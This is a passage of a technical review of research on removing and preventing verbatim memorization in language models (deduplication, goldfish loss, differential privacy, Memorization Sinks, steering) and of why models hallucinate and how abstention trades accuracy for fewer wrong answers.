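Rarity can't fully explain the damage. Natural text may also be hard to remove because a model uses the same components to recite it and to write in general. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) call this entanglement in *Memorization Sinks*. They tested for it by training a language model with 344 million parameters on 20,000 simple children's stories that appeared once each and 100 that appeared 128 times. In a second run, they attached random strings of tokens to 100 stories and repeated those 128 times instead.

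They then tried to remove the repeated material by switching off neurons. One method learned a mask to find the neurons responsible, and the other scored each neuron by its contribution to the memorized text. They wanted the loss to rise on the repeated material but not on new stories, and measured the change on both for each method.

Both methods damaged the model more when removing stories than when removing random strings. The scoring method was very effective at removing the random strings but not the stories. During training, the model's loss on the repeated stories had fallen along with its loss on new ones. By contrast, classifiers trained on data with some wrong labels usually learn the general pattern first and memorize the errors later, so an edit can separate the two more easily.

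This fits the contrast between the image classifier and OLMo-2. A random label or string has little in common with anything else a model learns, while a story shares its vocabulary, grammar and plot with thousands of others. Researchers often test methods of removing memorized text on random strings, and these results suggest that such tests make removal look easier than it is.

Ghosal and colleagues also prove that training can favour entanglement even where separation is possible. They consider a two-layer linear network that has learned a general task and must also memorize one example. The network could store the example in a new direction that no other input uses, which a developer could later delete without harm. Or it could spread the change over the k directions it already uses and a new one. Under their assumptions, training ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared strengths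 over all directions.

Suppose memorizing the example takes a change of size 2 and the network already uses nine directions. Storing the change separately adds 2² = 4 to the sum. Spreading it evenly over ten directions puts a change of 0.2 in each, which adds 10 × 0.2² = 0.4. Strengthening directions already in use adds at most another 0.2, because the theorem assumes they start out weak. The total is at most 0.6, so training won't store the change separately.

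The theorem is narrower than its title, "Memorization of Natural Sequences is Entangled", suggests. The proof assumes that a shared solution of this size fits every example, and shows only that training doesn't end at the separate one. Real language models are not linear and have many more layers. From the theorem and their experiments, Ghosal and colleagues conclude that entanglement is inevitable under ordinary training and that removal afterwards is "fundamentally limited". The experiments test two removal methods on one small model, which is good evidence that entanglement happens but weak support for these broader conclusions. They propose changing how the model trains.

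### Other ways to remove text

Some later work reports removing memorized text with much less damage to the model. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, tested GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. They switched off 729 of its 1,200 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The number of memorized passages that the model recited from a 32-token prompt fell from 5,540 to 473, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.1 to 9.2. Switching off the same number of heads at random raised perplexity to 147.

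This result suggests that memorized text and skills can sometimes be separated. But Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro selected the heads to preserve performance on Wikipedia text, and they didn't test arithmetic or recall of facts. The OLMo-2 results show that a small change in perplexity can accompany large losses in both.

A developer who knows which passages to remove can make smaller edits. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, adjust the outputs of a few neurons to block one passage at a time. In an earlier OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, blocking a single passage changed scores on three general tests by less than 0.4 points. After 50 passages, the scores fell by up to 2.2 points. After 100, perplexity rose from 16.6 to about 69 on average, and accuracy on factual questions dropped by 15 points. The damage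 varied widely with the order of the edits. With an older method called REVS, the model stayed stable through 100 edits, but 26% of the passages remained recoverable, compared with 3.7% with output vector editing.

The measured rate of recitation also depends on how many outputs are checked. Hakimi and colleagues edited the model to remove one passage at a time. It still produced 14.5% of the passages when they checked only its most likely continuation, and 24.5% when they checked 21 outputs per passage, including random samples. Merullo and colleagues checked only the most likely continuation, so their 3.4% probably understates what a determined user could recover.

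The curvature edit's effect on other skills is also uncertain. Merullo and colleagues tried thresholds from 60% to 90% but report the skill tests only for the 60% edit. Measuring the remaining skill at each level of recitation might reveal a milder edit that spares most of the arithmetic. They tested language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) argues that a larger model can learn parts of the data that a smaller one would miss even with unlimited training. A large model may therefore keep different, more valuable things in its rarely used components.

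Merullo and colleagues also did not train the model further after the edit. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the work, calls the edit "heavy-handed" and suggests retraining the model on a few lost skills, such as arithmetic. That might fix the sheep problem, since new sums are easy to generate. Rare facts would be harder to restore, because the developer would need to know which ones the model had lost. Merullo and colleagues also expect that further training would bring back some of the memorized text.

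## Can regurgitation be prevented without that loss?

Developers can mostly prevent regurgitation of long passages without that loss. A developer who acts during training can keep a model from storing a novel word for word with little measured loss of skill, as long as the developer can recognise copies of the same text. Facts that appear in only one document are harder to handle, because a method that stops a model from learning a stranger's phone number usually also stops it from learning who runs an obscure company.

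### Removing duplicates

Most text that models recite appears many times in their training data, so the simplest remedy is to delete the repeats before training, which is called deduplication. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorized text as models trained on deduplicated data. It also cites evidence that memorization grows faster than the number of copies, and that models seldom memorize passages with few copies.

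Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, explain why a model needs so many copies of a passage to memorize it. They tracked the loss on repeated passages while the Pythia family of models trained. Between two appearances of a passage, updates from other texts pushed the parameters in conflicting directions, and the model partly forgot the passage.

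Developers often repeat good sources so that the model learns more from them, and deduplication removes that benefit. Ghosal and colleagues trained models on web text plus a small set of children's stories. Models that saw the stories repeatedly predicted new stories better than models that saw each story only once.

The other difficulty is that a search for identical documents will miss near-copies. A news agency's article, for example, may appear on hundreds of sites, each with its own headline, advertisements and footer.

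### Leaving tokens out of the loss

The goldfish loss keeps the repeated text but never trains the model to predict some of its tokens. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, define it as

loss = −(1/|G|) × sum over positions i of G_i log P(token i | earlier tokens)

G_i is 0 for the masked tokens, about one in k, and 1 for the rest, and |G| is the number of unmasked tokens. The model still uses the masked tokens as context for later ones. But when it generates the passage, it has to guess each masked token, and a wrong guess usually leads it away from the original.

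The gaps must fall in the same places in every copy, or the model will eventually learn every token from one copy or another. Hans and colleagues therefore use the preceding h tokens to determine whether to mask the next one. A hash function turns those h tokens into a number between 0 and 1, and the training program masks the next token if the number is below 1/k. If h is too small, the model fails to learn common phrases in full. With h = 7, for instance, it might never learn to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" with "Power".

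In their harshest test, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of them with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss at k = 4. They also trained models of about 1 billion parameters from scratch and found no systematic difference between the two losses on standard benchmarks. Masking a quarter of the tokens slowed learning, however, and the goldfish model needed training on 26.7 billion tokens to match the loss of an ordinary model trained on 20 billion.

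*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) later masked far fewer tokens, only 2% (k = 50), in models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. It measured regurgitation with Rouge-L, the share of a passage that the output reproduces in the right order, with gaps allowed. After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. The goldfish models' benchmark results were as good or better.

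Masking 2% of tokens works because recited passages are much longer than facts. A three-token fact has a 94% chance (0.98³) of containing no masked token, while a 500-token passage has a chance of about 1 in 24,000. Masking 2% therefore keeps most of the rare facts that the curvature edit destroyed, whereas at k = 4 more than half of three-token facts would lose at least one token. But it does little to protect a phone number, which is also short, and about 36% of 50-token passages would contain no masked token.

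The largest trial used two openly released Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (2025) reports that they were trained on 15 trillion tokens with 2% masked. The team had planted passages from old books in the data, up to 128 times each. When prompted with the start of a passage, both models scored about 0.18, the same as for books they had never seen. Always choosing the most likely token made the models repeat themselves, which could have lowered the scores artificially, but random sampling gave varied text and equally low recall.

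It is hard to know how much of this is due to the goldfish loss. A model that had memorized everything except the masked tokens should reproduce about 50 tokens before reaching a gap. Apertus 70B's longest exact match averaged only about six tokens, so something else, perhaps forgetting over a long training run, probably helped. The team's 3-billion-parameter trial of the new recipe doesn't isolate the goldfish loss's effect on capability either, because it also changed the optimiser and several other components.

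The method failed on near-copies here too. Of 10,672 test passages, the models largely reproduced 22, all from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. Web versions of these works have different line breaks from the planted versions. One extra line break changes the hash, which moves the gaps, so the model learns from one version what the other left out.

*Democratizing AI* (2025) applied the goldfish loss to existing models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, masking half the tokens during further training on Wikipedia articles. Exact recitation fell to about the same level as for articles outside the experiment, though it rose slightly in the larger model, probably because that model had memorized some of the masked tokens in its original training.

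Hans and colleagues do not guarantee that the text can't be extracted, and a goldfish model still shows signs of having been trained on it. In one test, they identified more than 60% of the training articles while wrongly flagging no more than one in a thousand unseen articles.

### A mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy does come with a guarantee about how much any one piece of data can change the result of training. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one piece, and let S be any set of possible trained models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such choice,

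P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter Google model trained from the start with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each piece of training data is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Suppose a ten-digit phone number appears in only one sequence. A model trained without that sequence would have about a 1 in 10 billion chance of producing the number. Since e² is about 7.4, training on the sequence can raise the chance to no more than about 8.5 in 10 billion. By the same arithmetic, the chance of correctly stating a birthday that appears in only one obituary can't rise above about 2%, or 7.4 in 365. Here the loss of capability follows from the definition, because a model that satisfies this guarantee can't reliably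 state facts that it could have learned only from one sequence.

To meet the guarantee, the training program computes a separate gradient for each sequence, shrinks any gradient above a fixed size, and adds random noise. Averaging over more sequences weakens the noise relative to the signal, so each VaultGemma update used about 518,000 sequences, or 530 million tokens, compared with at most 16.8 million tokens for Apertus 70B.

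Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, and it never produced the next 50, even when they counted near matches with up to 10% edits. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorized some text. The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of Gemma 3 1B and of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
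|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not given |

All but the first are multiple-choice tests, on which guessing earns 25 to 33%. After subtracting the guessing score, VaultGemma keeps about 80% of Gemma 3's score on social situations, 58% on school science, 39% on sentence completion and 28% on trivia. We would expect the large loss on trivia from Feldman's argument about rare facts. The loss on sentence completion suggests that the noise also slows learning of common patterns. Part of the gap may be unrelated to privacy, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older architecture and training recipe.

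Using differential privacy only in fine-tuning, the later training on a specific task, also lowers accuracy substantially. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.2 1B on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 79.5% without privacy, 48.3% at ε = 8 and 46.2% at ε = 3, while guessing would give about 33%. Relaxing the privacy guarantee from ε = 3 to ε = 8 therefore recovered only 2.1 percentage points.

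The guarantee is also weak for repeated text. Google's data mix could include a document up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each copy separately. For seven copies together, ε can be as high as 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. Hans and colleagues point out that the goldfish loss works better on text with many identical copies. Differential privacy is strongest for text that appears once. Models seldom reproduce such text anyway, but they learn rare facts from it.

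### Giving repeated text its own neurons

A developer could instead let the model memorize repeated text in a known part of the network and delete that part after training. Ghosal and colleagues, whose experiments on entanglement led them to doubt methods that remove memorized text after ordinary training, first tried the obvious approach of dividing the neurons in each layer's MLP block into a memorization group and a general group. Repeated stories could update only the memorization neurons, and all other text could update only the general ones.

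The model learned more slowly than one trained normally, even with all its neurons in place, because the general neurons received no training from the repeated stories, which also teach grammar and plot. Deleting the memorization neurons then made the model worse, and the damage grew as training went on. The two groups received separate updates but both contributed to every prediction, so the general neurons adapted to the memorization neurons' output.

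Ghosal and colleagues' solution, Memorization Sinks, trains the general neurons on every text. In their small test model, these were 70% of the neurons in each MLP block, and the other 30% formed a pool of "sinks". Each document's ID switches on its own selection of 30% of the pool, which is the same every time the document appears. These selections overlap because there are far fewer sink neurons than documents. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

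The design relies on the forgetting that Eichin and colleagues observed. Updates from other documents tend to erase what the general neurons memorize about one document before that document returns. A sink neuron is switched off for about 70% of other documents, so what it memorizes lasts longer. The sinks come to hold the exact wording, while the general neurons keep what many documents have in common. The general neurons can't learn to depend on particular sinks, because the active sinks change from one document to the next.

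Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens. After normal training, the loss on repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Deleting the sinks closed more than half of this gap. The loss on new stories still matched that of normal training, so the model kept the benefit of repetition that is lost with deduplication.

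Closing half the gap in loss between memorized and new stories may be enough to stop most recitation. Suppose the loss per token is 0.01 on memorized stories and 2 on new ones. At the halfway point, the model gives each correct token a probability of about 37%, so its chance of reciting 50 tokens in a row is negligible. But some passages may still be well memorized even when the average loss is that high, and Ghosal and colleagues leave tests of deliberate extraction to future work.

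The method also requires giving copies of the same document the same ID. In the small test model, it still worked when up to 10% of the repeats had the wrong ID, but it worked much less well at 50%. Nobody has shown how accurately a developer could assign IDs to near-copies across trillions of tokens.

Gradient routing divides a network by type of data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) uses it to remove a whole subject, which is easier to separate out than each individual document. The method reserves some neurons and attention heads for the subject, and text labelled as belonging to it can update only those. Training on text known to be about something else happens with the reserved parts switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. This addresses the dependence that spoiled Ghosal and colleagues' first attempt. Text with an uncertain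 label updates the whole network.

Shilov and colleagues used gradient routing to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. At the same loss on other subjects, its loss on biology was higher than that of a model trained without the biology articles. An imperfect classifier had chosen those articles, and some biology inevitably remained in the rest of the data. With gradient routing, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject still tends to update the parts of the model reserved for that subject, because those parts already predict it best. In tests on models of 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into other parts as the models grew. Gradient routing took about 6% more computation to reach a given loss on general knowledge.

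*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds several removable modules to one model, each trained on a different type of data, so that a developer can give different users different capabilities. Both methods are designed to remove knowledge. They are evidence that a network can keep some material separate with modest drawbacks, but not that it could do so for millions of individual texts.

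### Intervening while the model writes

Methods that act during generation need no retraining. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, try to correct the model only at the tokens where it is reciting. To find them, they compare it with a reference model that knows the same kind of text but has had less exposure to the passages in question, such as an earlier version of the same model. The signal at position t is

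ω_t = log p_model(token t | earlier tokens) − log p_reference(token t | earlier tokens)

Suppose the training data contain "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". The model and the reference both expect "is" after "phone number", so ω is near zero even though the model is very confident. At the digits, the model might give the right one a probability of 90% and the reference 10%, which makes ω about 2.2. In a test where Zhang and colleagues knew which passages a model had seen, this kind of comparison scored 0.95 at picking out the tokens that depended on exposure, while the model's confidence alone scored 0.48 and guessing would score 0.5.

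The reference model isn't needed during generation. Beforehand, Zhang and colleagues use ω to divide positions in the training text into high-signal and low-signal ones. They then look for two directions in the model's hidden state h, the list of numbers that represents the text so far at a given layer. The "probe" u should respond strongly at high-signal positions, and a push along the "steer" v should make the memorized token less likely. They choose the pair that maximises

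uᵀMv, where M = sum over high-signal positions of h gᵀ

Here g is the gradient of the log-probability of the training text with respect to h. The method fixes the probe's average squared response at low-signal positions to stop it from responding everywhere. A singular value decomposition gives the best pair directly. As the model generates text, a gate checks whether the magnitude of the probe's response, |uᵀh|, exceeds a threshold. If it does, the program replaces h with h − β(uᵀh)v, where β sets the strength of the correction. Otherwise, it leaves h unchanged.

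This method, Gated Subspace Steering, reduced recitation from 34.6% to zero in small arithmetic models that had memorized deliberately corrupted examples, and accuracy barely changed, from 97.00% to 96.98%. It harmed performance much more on ordinary text. In Pythia 6.9B, recitation fell from 89.3% to 7.0%, but perplexity rose from 19.5 to 29.2, an increase of 0.40 in loss per token. Two methods that switch off parts of the network left recitation at 30 to 33% while slightly improving perplexity, so much of the rise in perplexity may come from reducing recitation below about 30%.

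Researchers found the same contrast between random strings and stories when they tried to delete memorized text. Zhang and colleagues attribute the greater loss to the lack of a clean division in pretraining data between what to forget and what to keep. They also acknowledge that a high ω at a single token can reflect legitimate learning. The name of the company's chief executive produces the same signal as Alice's phone number, because in both cases one model has seen the answer and the other hasn't.

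A stricter gate acts only when the probe exceeds the threshold at two tokens in a row. In Pythia 2.8B, it kept most of the benefit. In Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, the ordinary gate cut recitation of the answers from 99.7% to 53.8% but lowered a score for useful performance from 0.98 to 0.78. The stricter gate kept that score at 0.94 but left recitation at 84.8%.

El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026), in *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, add a new layer just before the model chooses a token and train only that layer. During training, they add noise to the signals passing through the layer and penalize the amount of information it passes on. This compression is meant to preserve general meaning but remove the fine detail needed for exact wording.

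El Zein and colleagues also trained an ordinary extra layer on the same data for comparison. The table shows, for each book, how many overlapping passages Llama 3.1 8B would continue exactly with a probability of at least 0.1%.

| Book | Original model | Ordinary extra layer | Bottleneck layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Animal Farm* | 1,506 | 502 | 106 |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1,454 | 556 | 48 |
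| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 1,264 | 698 | 163 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | 1,432 | 1,219 | 957 |

Adding any layer produces much of the reduction in recitation and nearly all of the loss in ability. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from 64.0% to 60.0% with the ordinary layer and to 59.8% with the bottleneck. Qwen3 8B lost only 0.2 points with the bottleneck and also recited less. The layer slows generation by 9 to 10%. None of the six benchmarks isolates arithmetic or recall of rare facts, the skills that the curvature edit harmed most.

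Output filters don't change the model, so it keeps all its skills. Hakimi and colleagues mention MemFree, which blocks any run of n tokens that appears in the training data. The filter can also block text that people want word for word, such as a Bible verse or a software licence.

Filters that block exact copies can miss near-copies. If a filter blocks copied runs of 50 tokens, an output that changes every fiftieth token will pass while copying 98% of the text. A shorter limit catches more copying but also blocks more stock phrases. Hans and colleagues note that the compact lookup table such a filter uses, called a Bloom filter, is prone to missing near-duplicates. Researchers have found passages that a model almost never reproduces exactly but often reproduces with a few small edits.

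### Separated or only hidden?

Shilov and colleagues tested whether biology knowledge had been removed from a model by training the model on biology again and measuring how much text it took to bring the knowledge back. After a common unlearning method was applied to a finished model, it took 13 million tokens. After gradient routing, it took 92 million, slightly more than the 85 million needed by a model trained without the biology articles. By this measure, gradient routing had removed the knowledge, and it left the rest of the model largely intact.

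Memorization Sinks was designed to do the same for recited text, and the matching loss on new stories suggests it preserves capability for the right reason. The goldfish loss achieves a similar result in a different way, by letting the model learn most of the words and facts in a passage but not the unbroken sequence needed to recite it.

Gated steering, the bottleneck layer and output filters only hide the text. They leave the original parameters unchanged, so anyone who has the model's files can remove the added step and make the model recite the text again. El Zein and colleagues say that they reduce extraction but don't remove the content. That may be enough for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but it is little use for a model that anyone can download. Hiding text can also harm other skills, as the rise in Pythia's perplexity shows.

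There may be no general way to separate private short facts from useful ones, because a model learns both in the same way. The developer has to specify which facts are private. Google, for example, filtered certain personal information out of VaultGemma's data before training, even though it also trained the model with differential privacy.

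## Why do well-calibrated models invent facts, and does teaching them to abstain cost accuracy?

A language model that has never seen a person's birthday can still make one up. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Plausible falsehoods stated with confidence, like these, are called hallucinations.

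A model trained to low loss on a finite body of text will produce some hallucinations even if every sentence in that text is true. It can avoid them by abstaining, that is, by giving a reply such as "I don't know". Abstaining withholds some correct answers, but often far fewer than the wrong answers it prevents. Most tests don't measure this benefit because they score an abstention the same as a wrong answer.

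### Recognising a valid answer

Kalai and colleagues start from the idea that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. A set of plausible texts might consist of 365 sentences that each give the same person a different birthday. If V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of errors, then |V| = 1 and |E| = 364 in this example. The training distribution, which contains no errors, gives text x probability p(x), and the model gives it probability q(x).

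Now imagine a quiz that asks of each text, "Is it valid?" Half of the quiz examples come from p, and the other half are errors picked evenly at random from E. The model can take this quiz through a simple rule: label a text valid if q(x) is above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. Let err_iiv be the fraction of the quiz that the rule gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and let err be the probability that the model generates an error when it writes freely. Then

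err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term measures miscalibration. If T is the set of texts above the threshold, then δ = |q(T) − p(T)|, the gap between how often the model generates such texts and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The proof has two cases, one for each kind of quiz mistake. The first is accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model generates any error above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice as much. The second is rejecting a valid text. If B is the set of texts at or below the threshold, these mistakes make up p(B)/2 of the quiz, because p gives errors zero probability. The model's probability on B is within δ of p(B). At most |V|/|E| of that probability falls on valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each, and the rest falls on errors. Adding the two cases gives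 the bound.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. Each probability is below 1/364, so the rule rejects every date. It classifies all the errors in the quiz correctly but misclassifies all the valid examples, so err_iiv is 1/2. T is empty, so δ is zero. The model's error rate must then be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%. For a country's capital, a good model might give the right answer a probability of 99.9%. The rule then makes no mistakes, and the bound allows an error rate of zero.

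Training on cross-entropy keeps δ small, because δ measures the slope of the loss as a common factor s rescales the probabilities in T, and that slope is zero at a minimum. Apart from a constant, the rescaled model's loss is

−p(T) log s + log(1 − q(T) + s·q(T))

The slope of this expression at s = 1 is q(T) − p(T), which has absolute value δ. If T makes up 60% of the training distribution but the model assigns it only 50%, the slope is −0.1, so a slightly larger s would lower the loss. This assumes the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment.

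A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites an error-free training set, but both have a large δ. For the reciting model, T consists of the training texts, so δ is the share of the true distribution that those texts leave out. A perfect predictor would make no errors and have a δ of zero, but training one would take unlimited clean data, so models invent birthdays because their training data is finite.

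err_iiv can also be high when there is a pattern but the model can't represent it, so the bound covers these errors too. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't determine whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "She" or "He" at the start of the sentence is too far back. Kalai and colleagues prove that it must get at least half of these sentences wrong. A model that uses the whole sentence doesn't have this problem, but it still can't infer a stranger's birthday.

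### Facts that appear once

The number of singletons in the training data gives an estimate of how many facts are missing from it. Suppose a question comes up with frequency α. The probability that it never appears in N training examples is (1 − α)^N, so the share of future questions that are missing from the training data is, on average,

sum over all questions of α(1 − α)^N

The expected share of training examples that are singletons is the same sum with N − 1 in place of N, and the two sums are almost equal when N is large. If 20% of the training examples about birthdays are singletons, about 20% of future birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays were not in the training data. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

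Kalai and Vempala connected the estimate to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Their version had no questions in it and no option to abstain. Kalai and colleagues added both. In their setting, each question has one right answer, which chance picks independently of all the others, and the training text sometimes gives that answer and sometimes "I don't know". Let sr be the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples that are the only one to answer their question. With a probability of at least 99%, any model trained on N examples has

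err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the second and third terms come to about half a percentage point each. So if the singleton rate is 20%, a calibrated model gives a false birthday at least 18.9% of the time. Kalai and colleagues round this to 20%: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to invent at least about 20% of birthdays. They also show how to build a calibrated model whose error rate, with these numbers, is at most 20.0%, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum.

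In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, the model that comes close to the minimum hallucination rate has memorized every fact in its training data, including the singletons, so it doesn't get those wrong. It gives the seen facts a total probability of one minus the singleton rate and spreads the rest evenly over statements it hasn't seen, nearly all of which are false. Memorizing rare examples makes a model more accurate, as Feldman argued, but it can't supply facts that never appeared in the training data.

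The theorem gives a minimum rate of invented facts, and models can exceed it. References to books and articles tend to appear in many places, including authors' web pages and CVs, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do, which would make these inventions ordinary defects.

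### Giving up calibration

Because the bound subtracts δ, a badly calibrated model might invent less. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first trained very simple models on 10,000 facts about films, each listing details such as actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly linearly from zero to about 50%, half the minimum for a perfectly calibrated model. The bound allows this because the models' calibration also got worse as singletons became more common.

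Miao and Kearns then trained small neural language models on made-up biographies and deliberately disturbed their calibration by repeating some examples. Their best-known result comes from T5-Small, with a singleton rate of about 28%. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each. The model became overconfident about those, generated them more often, and produced about 40% fewer false biographies. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about where it was before the repetition began, whereas under ordinary training it would have kept improving slowly.

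Results were weaker for GPT-2, whose architecture is closer to that of current chatbots. Repeating examples late in training made it hallucinate more often, and repeating them at the start reduced hallucinations by only 8 to 10%. Repeating documents to reduce hallucination may also undo the benefit of deduplication.

Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that poor calibration alone doesn't prevent hallucination. They show that hallucination depends on how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, a quantity they call innovation. Following Kalai and Vempala, they assume that true statements are rare among plausible ones and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, so a model can only pick among them at random. Suppose 10% of a model's output consists of birthdays for people it has never seen. On average, one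 in 365 of those will be right, so about 9.97% of the output will be false however well or badly calibrated the model is.

Under the same two assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's minimum shrank as the training set grew, so enough data might have made hallucination avoidable. Das and Srivastava's minimum doesn't depend on the training set's size. More data can still help by leaving fewer facts unseen, but it doesn't make a new arbitrary statement any more likely to be true. The second assumption limits the result to arbitrary facts, however. A model that has learned to add can get 17 + 38 right even if that sum is missing from its training data.

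### When a guess is worth making

After pretraining, developers can train a model to abstain. Many such methods reduce hallucination. The resulting models should no longer be calibrated in the sense of a small δ, because they decline to state dates that the pretrained model would have made up. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because developers choose between models using tests that reward guessing. They reviewed ten influential evaluations and found only one that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gives very little. The usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

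Under that rule, a model with a 30% chance of being right expects to earn 0.3 from a guess and 0 from abstaining. Even a random birthday is worth 1/365. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. If the probability of being right is c, a guess earns on average

c − (1 − c)L

With c = 0.3 and L = 1, this is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the model should abstain. The expression is positive when c(1 + L) > L, so guessing pays only if c is above the threshold

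t = L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 1 makes the threshold 50%, 3 makes it 75%, and 9 makes it 90%. An examiner can get the same effect without penalties by giving t points for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns the three scores into 0, 1 and −L.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question. A made-up expansion of an acronym usually does little harm, while a made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which include the penalty in the question itself. Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams, but showing them to the model allows one test to check whether it guesses less as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues also want existing benchmarks to adopt such rules, because a separate hallucination test has little influence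 when dozens of better-known tests reward guessing.

### How many right answers are lost

Comparing models by accuracy alone can be misleading. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the other 63.2%. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, so it had higher accuracy but made nearly four times as many errors.

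When each question came with an instruction to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% with the same instruction. GPT-5-mini's error rate rose to 76.7%. So by abstaining, the model had withheld correct answers to 5.8% of the questions and wrong answers to 55.9%. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a tenth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

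In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues added a filter to four leading 2025 models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, and the same model judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The table shows the average score per question without the filter and then with it. A "penalty of 1" takes off one point for each wrong answer, and "rule stated" means the question included the scoring rule.

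| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

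The filter lowered ordinary accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at the first column would reject it. But it raised every score that included a penalty. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the filter lowered this share from 28% to 9% and accuracy by 10 points. For GPT-5, it lowered the share from 44% to 14% and accuracy by 7 points. Grok 4 lost the most accuracy, 13 points, but its share of wrong answers fell by 32 percentage points. For all four models, the filter was worth using if the penalty for a wrong answer was more than about half a point.

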